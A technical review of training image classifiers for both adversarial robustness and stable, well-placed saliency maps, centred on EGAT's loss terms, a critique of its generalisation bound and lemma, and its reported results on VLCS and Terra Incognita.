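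$$\ell(x,y)+\max_{x'}\big(\ell(x',y)-\ell(x,y)\big)=\max_{x'}\ell(x',y),$$

which is exactly adversarial training. A plain sum lets scores cancel, however. Scores of +5 and −4.9 add up to only 0.1, while their L1 norm is 9.9. Adversarial training therefore limits the total change in loss but controls the individual pixel scores only loosely. In the other direction, computing the gradient only at the start of the line turns the objective into a penalty on all input gradients.

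The L1 norm is never smaller than the sum, so with $\lambda=1$ the new objective is at least as large as the adversarial loss, and making it small would also make the classifier robust. In practice, training left the objective far too large. On MNIST the classification loss ended near 1 and the map penalty stayed between 10 and 20. Chen, Wu and colleagues suspected that the second derivatives needed for training were numerically unstable or that the network architecture was unsuitable.

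In their results, the map penalty produced more stable maps than adversarial training but lower accuracy under attack. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was 81.4% with the map penalty and 92.5% with adversarial training. When an attacker distorted the maps while keeping the label, 71.4% of the 100 most important pixels stayed the same with the penalty, compared with 62.6% with adversarial training. On photographs of flowers, the penalty gave 24.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 41.9%, and the overlap of the top 1,000 pixels was 64.7%, compared with 55.9%. Adding the adversarial loss to the penalty raised accuracy on the flowers to 47.1% and the overlap to 66.3%.

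Chen, Wu and colleagues also thought it plausible that stable attributions would help remove spurious correlations, but did not test this. The calibration patch is a reason to doubt it, since a network's attributions could be stable and still highlight the patch.

### Do better maps bring robustness?

Noack, Ahern and colleagues, in *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether a network becomes robust if training gives it readable gradients. Let $J_c(x)$ be the gradient of the correct class's score and $I(x)$ a target map. Their loss is

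$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y)-\lambda_d\cos\big(J_c(x),I(x)\big)+\lambda_m\|J_c(x)\|.$$

The cosine rewards gradients that point in the same direction as the target, and the last term keeps them small. The targets were SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network, with the weaker values set to zero.

On CIFAR-10, they attacked the networks with 40 steps of PGD and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The network trained on the robust maps reached 14.3% accuracy under attack, compared with almost zero for standard training. Target maps from a standard network gave 1.8%, and robust maps with their pixels shuffled gave 1.9%. Penalizing the gradients of all class scores, without any target map, gave 2.5%. Clean accuracy was between 84% and 86% in all four cases, but the differences under attack show that the content of the target maps mattered.

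A second experiment on MNIST shuffled a growing share of the pixels in each target map. Accuracy under attack fell as the share grew, even though the network's gradients also became smaller. Smaller gradients alone therefore can't explain the benefit of good maps.

However, those maps came from a network that had itself been adversarially trained, and its own accuracy in the CIFAR-10 test was 25.4%. Its maps carry information about which features survive an attack, whereas a person's outline of a bird does not show which features inside it are robust. Noack and colleagues argue that the method does more than copy that network, because smoothed maps usually worked better than the network's plain gradients. They do not present the method as a practical defence, since it requires an adversarially trained network. They also averaged their figures over three random starts of the attack, whereas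 a real attacker would keep whichever start succeeded.

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, needed no target maps. They began with a saliency method whose pixel scores add up to the class score. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 8 for "heron" and 2 for "egret". To change the label to "egret", an attacker has to close a gap of 6 by lowering one score, raising the other, or both. The two saliency maps must then change by at least 6 in total. Writing $I(x,c)$ for the map of class $c$, $f_c(x)$ for its score, $y$ for the original label and $y'$ for the new one, this gives

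$$\tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1+\|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\Big)\ge\tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big).$$

If training keeps the left side below the right for every permitted change, no attack can succeed. The maps for both classes are needed because an attacker could raise the egret score without changing the heron map.

Boopathy and colleagues used class activation maps, a simpler forerunner of Grad-CAM, and penalised their change under attack. In the version called Int, the attack searches for the perturbation that changes the maps most, while in Int2 it searches for the one that raises the classification loss most. Both versions penalise the resulting change in the maps. The table gives accuracy under 200 steps of PGD for networks trained with perturbation budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

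| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial | 98.0% | 89.0% | 0.0% | 72.0% | 17.0% | 8.5% |
| Int | 95.0% | 79.0% | 14.0% | 73.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% |
| Int2 | 95.0% | 84.5% | 38.5% | 69.0% | 29.0% | 22.0% |

A version that penalised only the correct class's map reached just 12.5% accuracy on MNIST against attacks with a budget of 0.3, as expected from the argument about two maps.

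These are the best results for a map penalty without an adversarial classification loss, and the attack was fairly strong. Accuracy fell as the number of steps and the budget grew, which is evidence against the simplest forms of gradient masking. But Boopathy and colleagues tested only 200 images per dataset, so each figure could easily be off by several points, and they used neither AutoAttack nor a gradient-free attack. The adversarially trained baseline for CIFAR-10 was also weak. Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD with a much wider network. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, Int2 reached 26.0%, slightly below the 28.5% reached by adversarial training. The experiments are good evidence that a map penalty can produce robustness, but they give little reason to think it works better than adversarial training.

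The inequality also explains the robustness. Because the maps add up to the class scores, limiting changes in the maps limits changes in the scores. The objective does not favour the bird over the water, so a network could satisfy it with a perfectly stable map of the background.

Boopathy and colleagues also retrained a network with Chen, Wu and colleagues' penalty. On MNIST, its accuracy was 90.5% against a ten-step PGD attack and 0.5% against a hundred-step one. They used a coarser approximation of Integrated Gradients to save time, so their version may have been weaker than the original. Even so, testing with only the ten-step attack would have made a nearly defenceless network look robust.

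### Changing map stability without changing adversarial accuracy

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Boopathy and colleagues. They first strengthened adversarial training in steps and found that accuracy under attack and the robustness of the maps rose together. They then added a second term to adversarial training,

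$$\ell(f_\theta(x^{\text{adv}}),y)+\lambda\,\|I(x+\zeta)-I(x)\|,$$

where $\zeta$ is random noise and $I$ is the gradient multiplied by the input. A positive $\lambda$ penalises changes in the map and a negative one rewards them.

To measure a map's robustness, they let an attacker push it towards the map of another image and recorded the remaining distance, so a larger distance means a less successful attack. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the distance (in units of $10^{-7}$) was 6.9 with adversarial training alone, 1.3 with a positive $\lambda$ and 7.6 with a negative one. Accuracy under attack stayed between 34.9% and 35.3%. Oddly, a positive $\lambda$, which penalises changes in the map, seemed to make the map easier to manipulate.

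The distance measure may explain part of this. Before the attack, the distances to the target maps were 16.9, 3.6 and 19.0. The attack reduced them to about 41%, 36% and 40% of those values, so the results differ much less in relative terms. A positive $\lambda$ can shrink all the saliency values, which brings all the maps closer together. Chen, Huang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the distances before the attack.

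There are other reasons for caution. All the networks in this comparison had adversarial training, which may have kept their accuracy steady whatever happened to the maps. The attack on the labels used only ten steps of PGD. In some Fashion-MNIST results, accuracy under attack is more than ten points above clean accuracy, which suggests an error. Accuracy under attack did change when the added term used plain gradients. A positive $\lambda$ lowered it from 35.1% to 29.7% in the small network and raised it from 29.1% to 37.7% in a ResNet-18.

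The two studies can both be right. Boopathy and colleagues penalised the worst change an attacker could cause in maps whose values add up to the class scores. Chen, Huang and colleagues started with networks that were already robust and penalised changes under random noise, using maps without that property. Stable maps protect the predicted label only if their stability also limits changes in the class scores.

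More recent work also treats stable saliency maps as a separate goal. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) compares methods by how much an attacker can change the attributions, and by validation accuracy, training time and design constraints. Measuring the worst-case change often requires second derivatives with respect to the input, so even evaluation takes a lot of compute.

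### Flat at the training images but not between them

A masked gradient penalty may also fail at its original task of removing a shortcut, because the output can still vary between the training images, as in the earlier example of the calibration patch. Heo and colleagues analysed this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its length scales set how far one has to move along a feature before the function changes much. Their model has a core feature $x_1$ and a shortcut $x_2$. They assumed that the gradient penalty had worked perfectly, so the slope along $x_2$ was zero at every training point. Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on how much the output changes when the shortcut moves by $\delta$:

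$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\ge\frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ stands for a quantity that grows at the same rate as the expression in brackets, and $\alpha/\beta$ is the average of one over the squared length scale. A very small ratio would make the bound small, but it would also restrict the model to very smooth functions. That is a problem if the label depends on a fine detail, such as the exact shape of a beak, because the output has to change quickly in response to it. In the Gaussian process, one could smooth the function with respect to the shortcut alone by giving the shortcut a separate length scale, but a deep network has no such separate control.

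The theorem covers regression with two features, so it doesn't prove anything about image classifiers. Heo and colleagues checked the idea on two-dimensional data with a three-layer network. The ideal decision boundary was a pair of vertical lines, since only the horizontal position should matter. With the gradient penalty alone, the boundary curved between the training points. Adding a strong penalty on the weights straightened it, and so did training directly against changes in the vertical coordinate without a weight penalty.

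The masked penalty can also shrink the gradients of core features, even though it does not include them. Suppose a network's score has a gradient of 4 for the core feature and 3 for the shortcut. Dividing all the scores by ten reduces the gradients to 0.4 and 0.3, and the squared penalty falls from 9 to 0.09. The network is less confident, but it still relies on the shortcut three quarters as much as on the core feature. Its decision boundary has not moved, so an attacker needs the same change to the image as before.

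Heo and colleagues saw signs of this on a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the image. The gradient penalty suppressed the digit's gradients as well as the decoy's. The median size of the gradient on the decoy half was 0.0023 with the penalty, compared with 6.7 for a network trained against perturbations of the decoy pixels. But the median ratio of the decoy gradient to the digit gradient was 0.26 with the penalty and only 0.05 with perturbations.

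Heo and colleagues noticed a similar effect in photographs of plant leaves, where a network had to detect disease without using the background. When the network was trained with the gradient penalty, its saliency maps lay entirely on the leaf but covered only a small part of it. Maps from the network trained with perturbations covered a wider area. In most of their benchmarks, combining perturbations with the gradient penalty gave the best results.

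## How can both kinds of training be combined in one objective?

Adversarial training and explanation-guided learning both work by changing the training loss, so a single objective can include both. EGAT adds an adversarial loss, an alignment loss and a regulariser to the ordinary classification loss. Chen and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{egl}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}},$$

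with weights $\lambda_1=0.5$, $\lambda_2=1$ and $\lambda_3=1$. The classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image.

### The adversarial loss

EGAT first uses PGD to find an adversarial example $x^{\text{adv}}$. This attack tries only to raise the classification loss and ignores the saliency map. The adversarial loss then compares the network's response to the two images:

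$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^{\text{adv}})\big)+\lambda_4\,\big\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x^{\text{adv}})\big\|_2,\qquad \lambda_4=0.2.$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For probabilities $p_k$ and $q_k$, it is $\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$. Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "heron" and 0.1 for "egret". If the attack changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. If it changes them to 0.4 and 0.6, which flips the label, the divergence is about 0.55.

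Mądry and colleagues trained the network to give adversarial examples the correct label, whereas the KL divergence doesn't use the label. If a network mistakes the heron for an egret with the same confidence before and after the attack, the divergence is zero, and only the classification loss can correct the mistake. The combination of cross-entropy on the unaltered image with a KL term comes from TRADES, an established variant of adversarial training. *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) extends TRADES much as EGAT does, by adding distances between Grad-CAM maps.

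Since $\lambda_4$ is inside the adversarial loss, the distance between the maps has an overall weight of only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a tenth of the weight of the alignment loss. The distance can also shrink without the maps becoming more stable. Chen and colleagues' formula for Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class probability, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues used the gradient of the score before it is converted to a probability. The gradient of a probability $p$ with respect to its score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at $p=0.90$ but only about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. If the code follows Chen and colleagues' formula and doesn't rescale the maps, a network can shrink its maps, and the distances between them, just by becoming more confident.

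### The alignment loss and the regulariser

The alignment loss is the binary cross-entropy between the saliency map and the guide map $M$. Averaged over the $N$ positions of the map, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{egl}}=-\frac1N\sum_i\Big[M_i\log\Phi_i(x)+(1-M_i)\log\big(1-\Phi_i(x)\big)\Big].$$

The saliency map and the guide map must both have values between 0 and 1. Where the guide map is 1, a saliency of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 and a saliency of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61. By default, Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the image as the guide map. This requires no annotation, but it gives a bright sky a higher guide value than a dark bird. They also tested guide maps drawn by people.

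The regulariser uses mixup, a method that trains on weighted averages of two images. Ordinary mixup can combine images from different classes and averages their labels too. EGAT combines only images $x$ and $x'$ of the same class, so the label $y$ stays the same. It draws a random $\beta$ between 0 and 1, forms the blend $\tilde x=\beta x+(1-\beta)x'$, and computes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\ell(f(\tilde x),y)+\big\|\beta\,\Phi(x)+(1-\beta)\,\Phi(x')-\Phi(\tilde x)\big\|_1+\|\Phi(x)\|_1.$$

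The first part rewards the correct label on the blend. The middle part favours a saliency map for the blend that matches the two original maps blended in the same proportions. For example, if $\beta=0.7$ and the heron is on the left in one photograph and on the right in the other, the target map keeps 70% of the left heron's saliency and 30% of the right heron's. The last part favours sparse maps.

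Blends lie much further from the training images than adversarial examples do, so they constrain the network on inputs that the attack never reaches. This partly addresses a problem found by Heo and colleagues, that a penalty can hold at the training images and fail between them. But blending images within a class does little to stop the network from associating the class with its usual background. If 95% of waterbirds appear over water, about 90% of random pairs of waterbirds show water in both images.

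The sparsity penalty also works against the alignment loss wherever the guide is grey. If both average over positions and have a weight of 1, the saliency value that minimises their sum is

$$\Phi_i=1-\sqrt{1-M_i}.$$

A guide value of 1 still gives a saliency of 1, but 0.5 gives only 0.29 and 0.2 gives 0.11. The combined target is therefore the guide with its intermediate values lowered. If the code instead sums the sparsity penalty over positions, as the norm in the formula suggests, sparsity has a much stronger effect.

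### One training step

In order, a training step goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of 32 labelled images and make a greyscale copy of each one as its guide map.
2. Pass the images through the network, and compute the classification loss and the Grad-CAM maps.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run ten steps of PGD on each image, with a budget of 0.02, to raise the classification loss.
4. Pass the resulting adversarial examples through the network. Compute the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities and the distance between the old and new maps.
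5. Compare the map of each unaltered image with its guide map.
6. Blend each image with another image of the same class, pass the blend through the network, and compute the regulariser.
7. Add up the losses with their weights, and change the network's weights a little in the direction that lowers the total.

This example uses invented numbers for one image. A probability of 0.9 for the correct class gives a classification loss of 0.11. With a KL divergence of 0.23 and a distance of 0.5 between the maps, the adversarial loss is 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.33, which contributes 0.16 after weighting. The alignment loss of 0.62 and the regulariser of 0.65 are added at full weight, so the total is 1.54. The change in the map under attack contributes only 0.05 of this.

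In their experiments, Chen and colleagues start from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. They train it for 5,000 steps with dropout, using the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.0001, and keep the version with the highest validation accuracy. Penalties on Grad-CAM maps take less computation than penalties on pixel gradients. In a ResNet-50, only a pooling step and one linear layer come after the last convolutional layer, so the gradient that Grad-CAM uses is simple to compute and differentiate.

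### A stable map and a map in the right place

The stability term and the alignment term correct different faults. Suppose a photograph shows a heron over water, and its guide map is 1 for the bird and 0 for the water. One network has a saliency of 0.2 on the bird and 0.8 on the water, and the attack changes neither value. Its stability penalty is zero, but its alignment loss is 1.61 because its saliency is mostly on the water. A second network has saliencies of 0.8 on the bird and 0.2 on the water in the unaltered photograph, but the attack changes them to 0.3 and 0.7. The distance between its two maps is 0.71, but its alignment loss is only 0.22 because that loss uses only the unaltered photograph.

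Together, the two terms can keep the attacked image's map close to the guide, since by the triangle inequality

$$\|\Phi(x^{\text{adv}})-M\|\le\|\Phi(x^{\text{adv}})-\Phi(x)\|+\|\Phi(x)-M\|.$$

This is a sound reason for using both, but the inequality applies only to the adversarial example that PGD found, and PGD was not optimizing for changes that distort the map.

Another weakness of training for stability, noted by Hahnemann and colleagues, is that a network can satisfy a pure stability loss by producing the same map for every image. Their extensions of adversarial training prevent this by penalising differences from the maps the original network produced before adversarial training. But if those maps highlight the water, the penalty trains the network to keep highlighting it. EGAT's guide map also prevents a constant map, and a good guide can correct errors in the original network's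 maps.

Hahnemann and colleagues tested how much the stability term adds to ordinary adversarial training, using ResNet-20, a small network, on CIFAR-10. They attacked the Grad-CAM maps directly, trying to turn each map into a fixed square while keeping the predicted label. This never succeeded against networks trained with TRADES or two other standard forms of adversarial training, although these networks had trained only on attacks against the prediction. When they instead tried to change each map as much as possible, the average squared change for the same networks was at most 0.023. It was about 0.3 for networks trained with two methods that used this second attack during training and penalized map changes.

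The closest counterpart to EGAT in these experiments is TRADES with added map penalties and an attack on the prediction only. Its average squared map change was 0.013, somewhat better than the highest figure for the standard methods, 0.023. But its adversarial accuracy was 32.8%, while TRADES alone reached more than 40%. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the networks with map penalties had fewer rounds of fine-tuning, and it covers only one small network and one dataset. Still, it suggests that much of the stability in EGAT's maps may come from the KL term, and that the map distance could reduce accuracy under attack somewhat.

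The results also support Chen and colleagues' decision to attack only the prediction. Hahnemann and colleagues found that attacks on the saliency map kept improving for at least 200 PGD steps, whereas attacks on the prediction levelled off much sooner. Training against attacks on the map took about six times as long as standard adversarial training, and EGAT avoids this extra time.

Only the alignment term can shift a saliency map's focus from the water to the bird. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested how much such a shift changes the network's behaviour. They placed Fashion-MNIST clothes on CIFAR-10 photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background associated with the label, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images and was random in the main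 test set. They used exact outlines of the clothes as guide maps.

During training, Dembinsky and colleagues either penalised saliency outside the clothes or aligned the saliency map directly with the clothes' outline. On average, these penalties raised the share of saliency on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points, but raised accuracy on the random-shortcut test by at most 1.6 points. Adding training images that showed only the clothes raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, but improved the maps less. The researchers chose each penalty's strength by its accuracy on that same test, so these gains are, if anything, overstated.

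Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with all the losses together on images where the corner square matched the label 95% of the time. The network became more accurate without the shortcut, relied more on the clothes, and had maps that covered the clothes better, but the maps became less faithful in tests that altered the highlighted pixels. They suggest that the maps shifted towards the clothes more than the network's behaviour did. They used input gradients and no adversarial training, so their numbers don't apply to EGAT, but EGAT's alignment loss has the same weakness.

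### The generalisation bound

Chen and colleagues support EGAT with two theoretical results. They work within probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework for bounding how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Their analysis assumes that the network's output and its saliency map are both Lipschitz, which means that neither changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the image:

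$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2\le\kappa_f\|x-x'\|_2,\qquad \|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|_2\le\kappa_\Phi\|x-x'\|_2.$$

A small $\kappa_f$ means that predictions change slowly, and a small $\kappa_\Phi$ means that maps do. The analysis also assumes that the map is the gradient of the output with respect to the image, with a length of at most $G$. The loss for an image is the worst combination of a wrong label and a changed map that an attacker can produce:

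$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\Big(\mathbf{1}[\text{wrong label at }x+\delta]+\alpha\,\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2}{G}\Big).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for the 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $\alpha$ sets how much the map counts. Let $R$ be the average of this loss over all possible images, $\hat R$ its average over $n$ training images, and $d$ the number of values in an image. Theorem 1 states that, with a probability of at least $1-\rho$,

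$$R\le\hat R+\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(\kappa_f+\kappa_\Phi)\sqrt d+\log(1/\rho)}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The loss on new images exceeds the training loss by at most an amount that shrinks as the training set grows and is smaller for networks whose outputs and maps change slowly. The $\mathcal{O}$ leaves out a constant factor.

The proof first claims that the loss itself is Lipschitz in the image, which is false for the 0-1 loss. If two images are 0.001 apart on opposite sides of the decision boundary, the loss jumps from 0 to 1, which is 1,000 times the change in the image. Closer pairs give larger multiples without limit. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, whose analysis Chen and colleagues cite as a model, avoid this problem by using a ramp loss. It depends on the margin $t$, the correct class's score minus the highest other score:

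$$\phi_\gamma(t)=\begin{cases}1 & t\le 0\\ 1-t/\gamma & 0<t<\gamma\\ 0 & t\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

This loss falls gradually from 1 to 0 instead of jumping. The same change would repair this step of EGAT's proof, but it would multiply the output's Lipschitz constant by $2/\gamma$, or 20 for a margin $\gamma$ of 0.1. The training loss would also have to count images that the network classifies correctly by less than that margin.

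The next step, which bounds the Rademacher complexity, has a more serious fault. This complexity measures how well the functions that training could produce can fit random labels. The proof takes it to be of order $L\sqrt d/\sqrt n$ for losses with Lipschitz constant $L$. For general Lipschitz functions, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) instead derives a bound of order $L/n^{1/d}$. *Tighter Learning Guarantees on Digital Computers via Concentration of Measure* (2024) gives a similarly slow standard rate of $1/n^{1/(d+3)}$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is 150,528, and 4,000 images give $n^{1/d}\approx 1.00006$, so adding training images barely changes such a bound.

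These are upper bounds, so they don't rule out a faster rate. But Wu and colleagues also prove, for a regression problem with noisy labels, that on some data distributions every method restricted to functions with a fixed, sufficiently large Lipschitz constant needs a number of examples exponential in $d$. Photographs may well be easier than these worst cases, but a proof of a faster rate for them would have to use some property of photographs or of the network. EGAT's proof uses only the Lipschitz constants.

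Valid results of a different kind do contain a factor of $\sqrt d/\sqrt n$. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) shows that $\sqrt d$ may be unavoidable for networks under attack when their weight matrices have bounded norms. Xiao and colleagues prove an upper bound for deep, fully connected networks that contains $\sqrt d$ for L-infinity attacks and falls as $1/\sqrt n$. The bound also contains the product of the norms of all the layers' weight matrices, and it grows with the network's width and depth. EGAT has no term that limits these norms. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the product of the norms divided by the margin was larger after adversarial training than after standard training, so adversarial training made this bound weaker.

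Even if Theorem 1 were correct as stated, its bound would give little information at the scale of the experiments. The square root of 150,528 is about 388 and the square root of 4,000 is about 63, so the main term is about 6 times the sum of the Lipschitz constants, before the unknown constant factor. The 0-1 part of the loss cannot exceed 1, and the main term falls below 1 only if the Lipschitz constants add up to less than about 0.16. Reducing the multiplier from 6 to 0.1 would require about 15 million training images.

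Generalisation bounds for deep networks are often this loose, and researchers still use them to see which quantities matter. But Theorem 1 gives no reason to prefer EGAT to adversarial training. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the ordinary adversarial loss and removes $\kappa_\Phi$ from the proof's bound, so for the same network the extra map term makes the bound larger. EGAT's bound would be smaller only if EGAT reduced $\kappa_f$ enough to offset this increase, and Chen and colleagues measure neither constant.

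The loss in the theorem also assumes a stronger attack than the one used in training. The theorem's attack maximises the damage to the label and the map together, while EGAT's PGD attack maximises only the damage to the label. The loss measured on EGAT's adversarial examples may therefore be well below $\hat R$. Estimating $\hat R$ would need a carefully designed joint attack. Hahnemann and colleagues forged only 22.6% of the maps when they maximised the cross-entropy while pulling the map towards a square, but 99.3% when they targeted the most probable wrong class.

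### Lemma 1 and a changed background

Chen and colleagues' other result, Lemma 1, concerns two images with the same object on different backgrounds. It assumes that the object and the background occupy separate pixels and that the label depends only on the object. If $\Delta$ is the change in the background pixels and $\nabla_{\text{bg}}f$ is the gradient with respect to them, then

$$\|f(x_{\text{test}})-f(x_{\text{train}})\|\le\|\nabla_{\text{bg}}f(x_{\text{train}})\|\,\|\Delta\|+\frac{\kappa_\Phi}{2}\|\Delta\|^2.$$

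The proof follows a straight line from one image to the other and adds up the slope along the way. The starting slope on the background and $\kappa_\Phi$, which limits how fast the slope can change, together bound this total. The prediction therefore stays the same if the network starts with little sensitivity to the background and this sensitivity changes slowly.

The argument is valid if $\Phi$ is the input gradient. But EGAT trains on Grad-CAM maps, which can differ completely from the gradient. Each position in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 can respond to pixels anywhere in a 224-pixel image. Suppose the activation at the bird's position is $b+2w$, where $b$ measures the bird and $w$ measures the water, and the activation at the water's position is zero. The Grad-CAM map then highlights only the bird, even though the class score is twice as sensitive to the water as to the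 bird. Making such a map more stable or better aligned does not necessarily reduce either term in the lemma.

The Lipschitz assumption is reasonable for the Grad-CAM maps that EGAT trains on, but not for the input gradient that the lemma needs. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the network's input gradient also jumps and has no finite Lipschitz constant $\kappa_\Phi$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise reports that raw gradient maps do not meet this condition in practice. Grad-CAM uses activations that change continuously with the image, so a finite constant is much more plausible.

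Suppose the lemma did apply to the trained network. Its guarantee would still be far weaker for a new background than for an attack. A change of 0.02 in every value has an L2 length of about 7.8. Replacing half of the image with a background that differs by 0.3 on average changes 75,264 values and has a length of at least 82. The linear term grows about elevenfold and the quadratic term more than a hundredfold:

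| Change to the image | L2 length | Linear term if the slope is 0.01 | Quadratic term if $\kappa_\Phi$ is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 0.02 | 7.8 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Half the values change by 0.3 | 82 | 0.82 | 34 |

The output is a list of probabilities, so it can never change by more than $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41), and a bound of 34 is too loose to be useful. To keep the quadratic term below 0.5 for the new background, $\kappa_\Phi$ must be below about 0.00015. The linear term matters too, because a slope that an attacker can barely exploit still allows a new background to change the prediction.

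Chen and colleagues apply the lemma to adversarial examples and to images from a different source, but neither meets its conditions. The lemma describes a cut-and-paste test, such as moving the same bird from water to land. An attacker can change the bird's pixels as well as the background, so the bound would need the gradient over the whole image. In a photograph from another source, the bird usually has a different shape, size and position. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma's assumptions can fail when the features that determine a class vary between sources.

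The lemma also holds for any network that meets its assumptions, whether it has had EGAT, adversarial training or neither. Chen and colleagues conclude that EGAT networks have "provably smaller output deviation" than adversarially trained ones because they have a smaller background gradient and a smaller $\kappa_\Phi$. But the proof doesn't show that EGAT reduces either quantity. It assumes that EGAT makes the network less sensitive to the background, which is the claim in dispute. Even if both were smaller, this would only guarantee a lower upper limit on the change in output, and the actual change could still be larger.

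Gong and colleagues' approximation implies that L-infinity adversarial training already penalises gradients, including background gradients. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives the related result that, for another loss, adversarial training selects a classifier that balances accuracy and complexity against the average L1 norm of its gradients. EGAT replaces the usual adversarial classification loss with a KL term at half weight, so it could protect against small background changes more or less than the usual loss does.

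If EGAT reduces reliance on the background more than adversarial training does, the extra reduction most plausibly comes from the alignment loss, because the stability term doesn't favor a map of the bird over a map of the water. Whether the alignment loss has this effect depends on whether the guide marks the bird and whether moving the Grad-CAM map changes what the network uses. A direct test would train the same network with each method, then compare background gradients and accuracy when the same object appears on a new background.

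## What did EGAT achieve, and which part of it was responsible?

Chen and colleagues did not run that direct test. They evaluated EGAT on two collections of photographs, VLCS and Terra Incognita, which together have about 36,000 images. Each collection has four domains, or subsets from different sources. VLCS covers five kinds of object in pictures from four older datasets (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 and VOC2007). Terra Incognita has ten classes of pictures from camera traps at four places (Locations 38, 43, 46 and 100).

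In the main experiments, each domain had its own ResNet-50, with 60% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The attack was PGD with ten steps and a budget of 0.02, or about 5 levels out of 255. Chen and colleagues compared EGAT with standard training and six other methods:

- IGR is Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty on all input gradients.
- IGN is Chen, Wu and colleagues' penalty on changes in Integrated Gradients.
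- DMADA trains a network to represent images from different domains in a similar way.
- IRM looks for a predictor that works equally well across several environments.
- DRE adds a measure of uncertainty to explanation-guided learning.
- SGDrop hides the most salient features during training.

EGAT had the highest adversarial accuracy in all eight domains. On LabelMe it reached 55.66%, while the best baseline, DRE, reached 7.31%. At Location 46 it reached 42.4%, and no other method exceeded 3.9%. Its smallest lead was at Location 38, where it reached 54.5% and IGR reached 41.9%. Average adversarial accuracy across the eight domains was 56.5% for EGAT, 23.8% for DRE and 13.1% for standard training.

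Average clean accuracy was slightly higher with EGAT (85.7%) than with standard training (84.8%). EGAT was less accurate than standard training at three of the four Terra Incognita locations, by at most 1.1 points, and more accurate in the other five domains.

Chen and colleagues report 37% more adversarial accuracy for 16% more training time. The 37% is apparently a difference in percentage points, since it matches the gap on VLCS, where EGAT averages 62.8% and the two strongest baselines, DRE and IGR, both average 25.9%. The paper doesn't say which method the 16% is relative to. It is very unlikely to be standard training, because ten steps of PGD would make training several times slower unless something else, such as loading the images, took up most of the time. One of the slower baselines is more likely. EGAT also worked with two smaller networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet, which took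 less time to train. Once trained, an EGAT network classifies new images as fast as any other network of the same design.

### Other attacks

Chen and colleagues also tried four attacks with budgets from 0.01 to 0.04. FGSM did only moderate damage, and most methods kept at least 50% accuracy at the largest budget. MI-FGSM, which takes several steps and carries momentum between them, reduced most baselines to nearly zero at a budget of 0.03, while EGAT kept about half of its clean accuracy or more on VLCS. PGD had a similar effect on VLCS. On Terra Incognita, large PGD budgets reduced EGAT's accuracy to between 10% and 20% and that of most baselines to about zero. SCA, which uses an image generator to make changes that fit the picture's content, lowered every method's accuracy, and EGAT was the best or close to the best.

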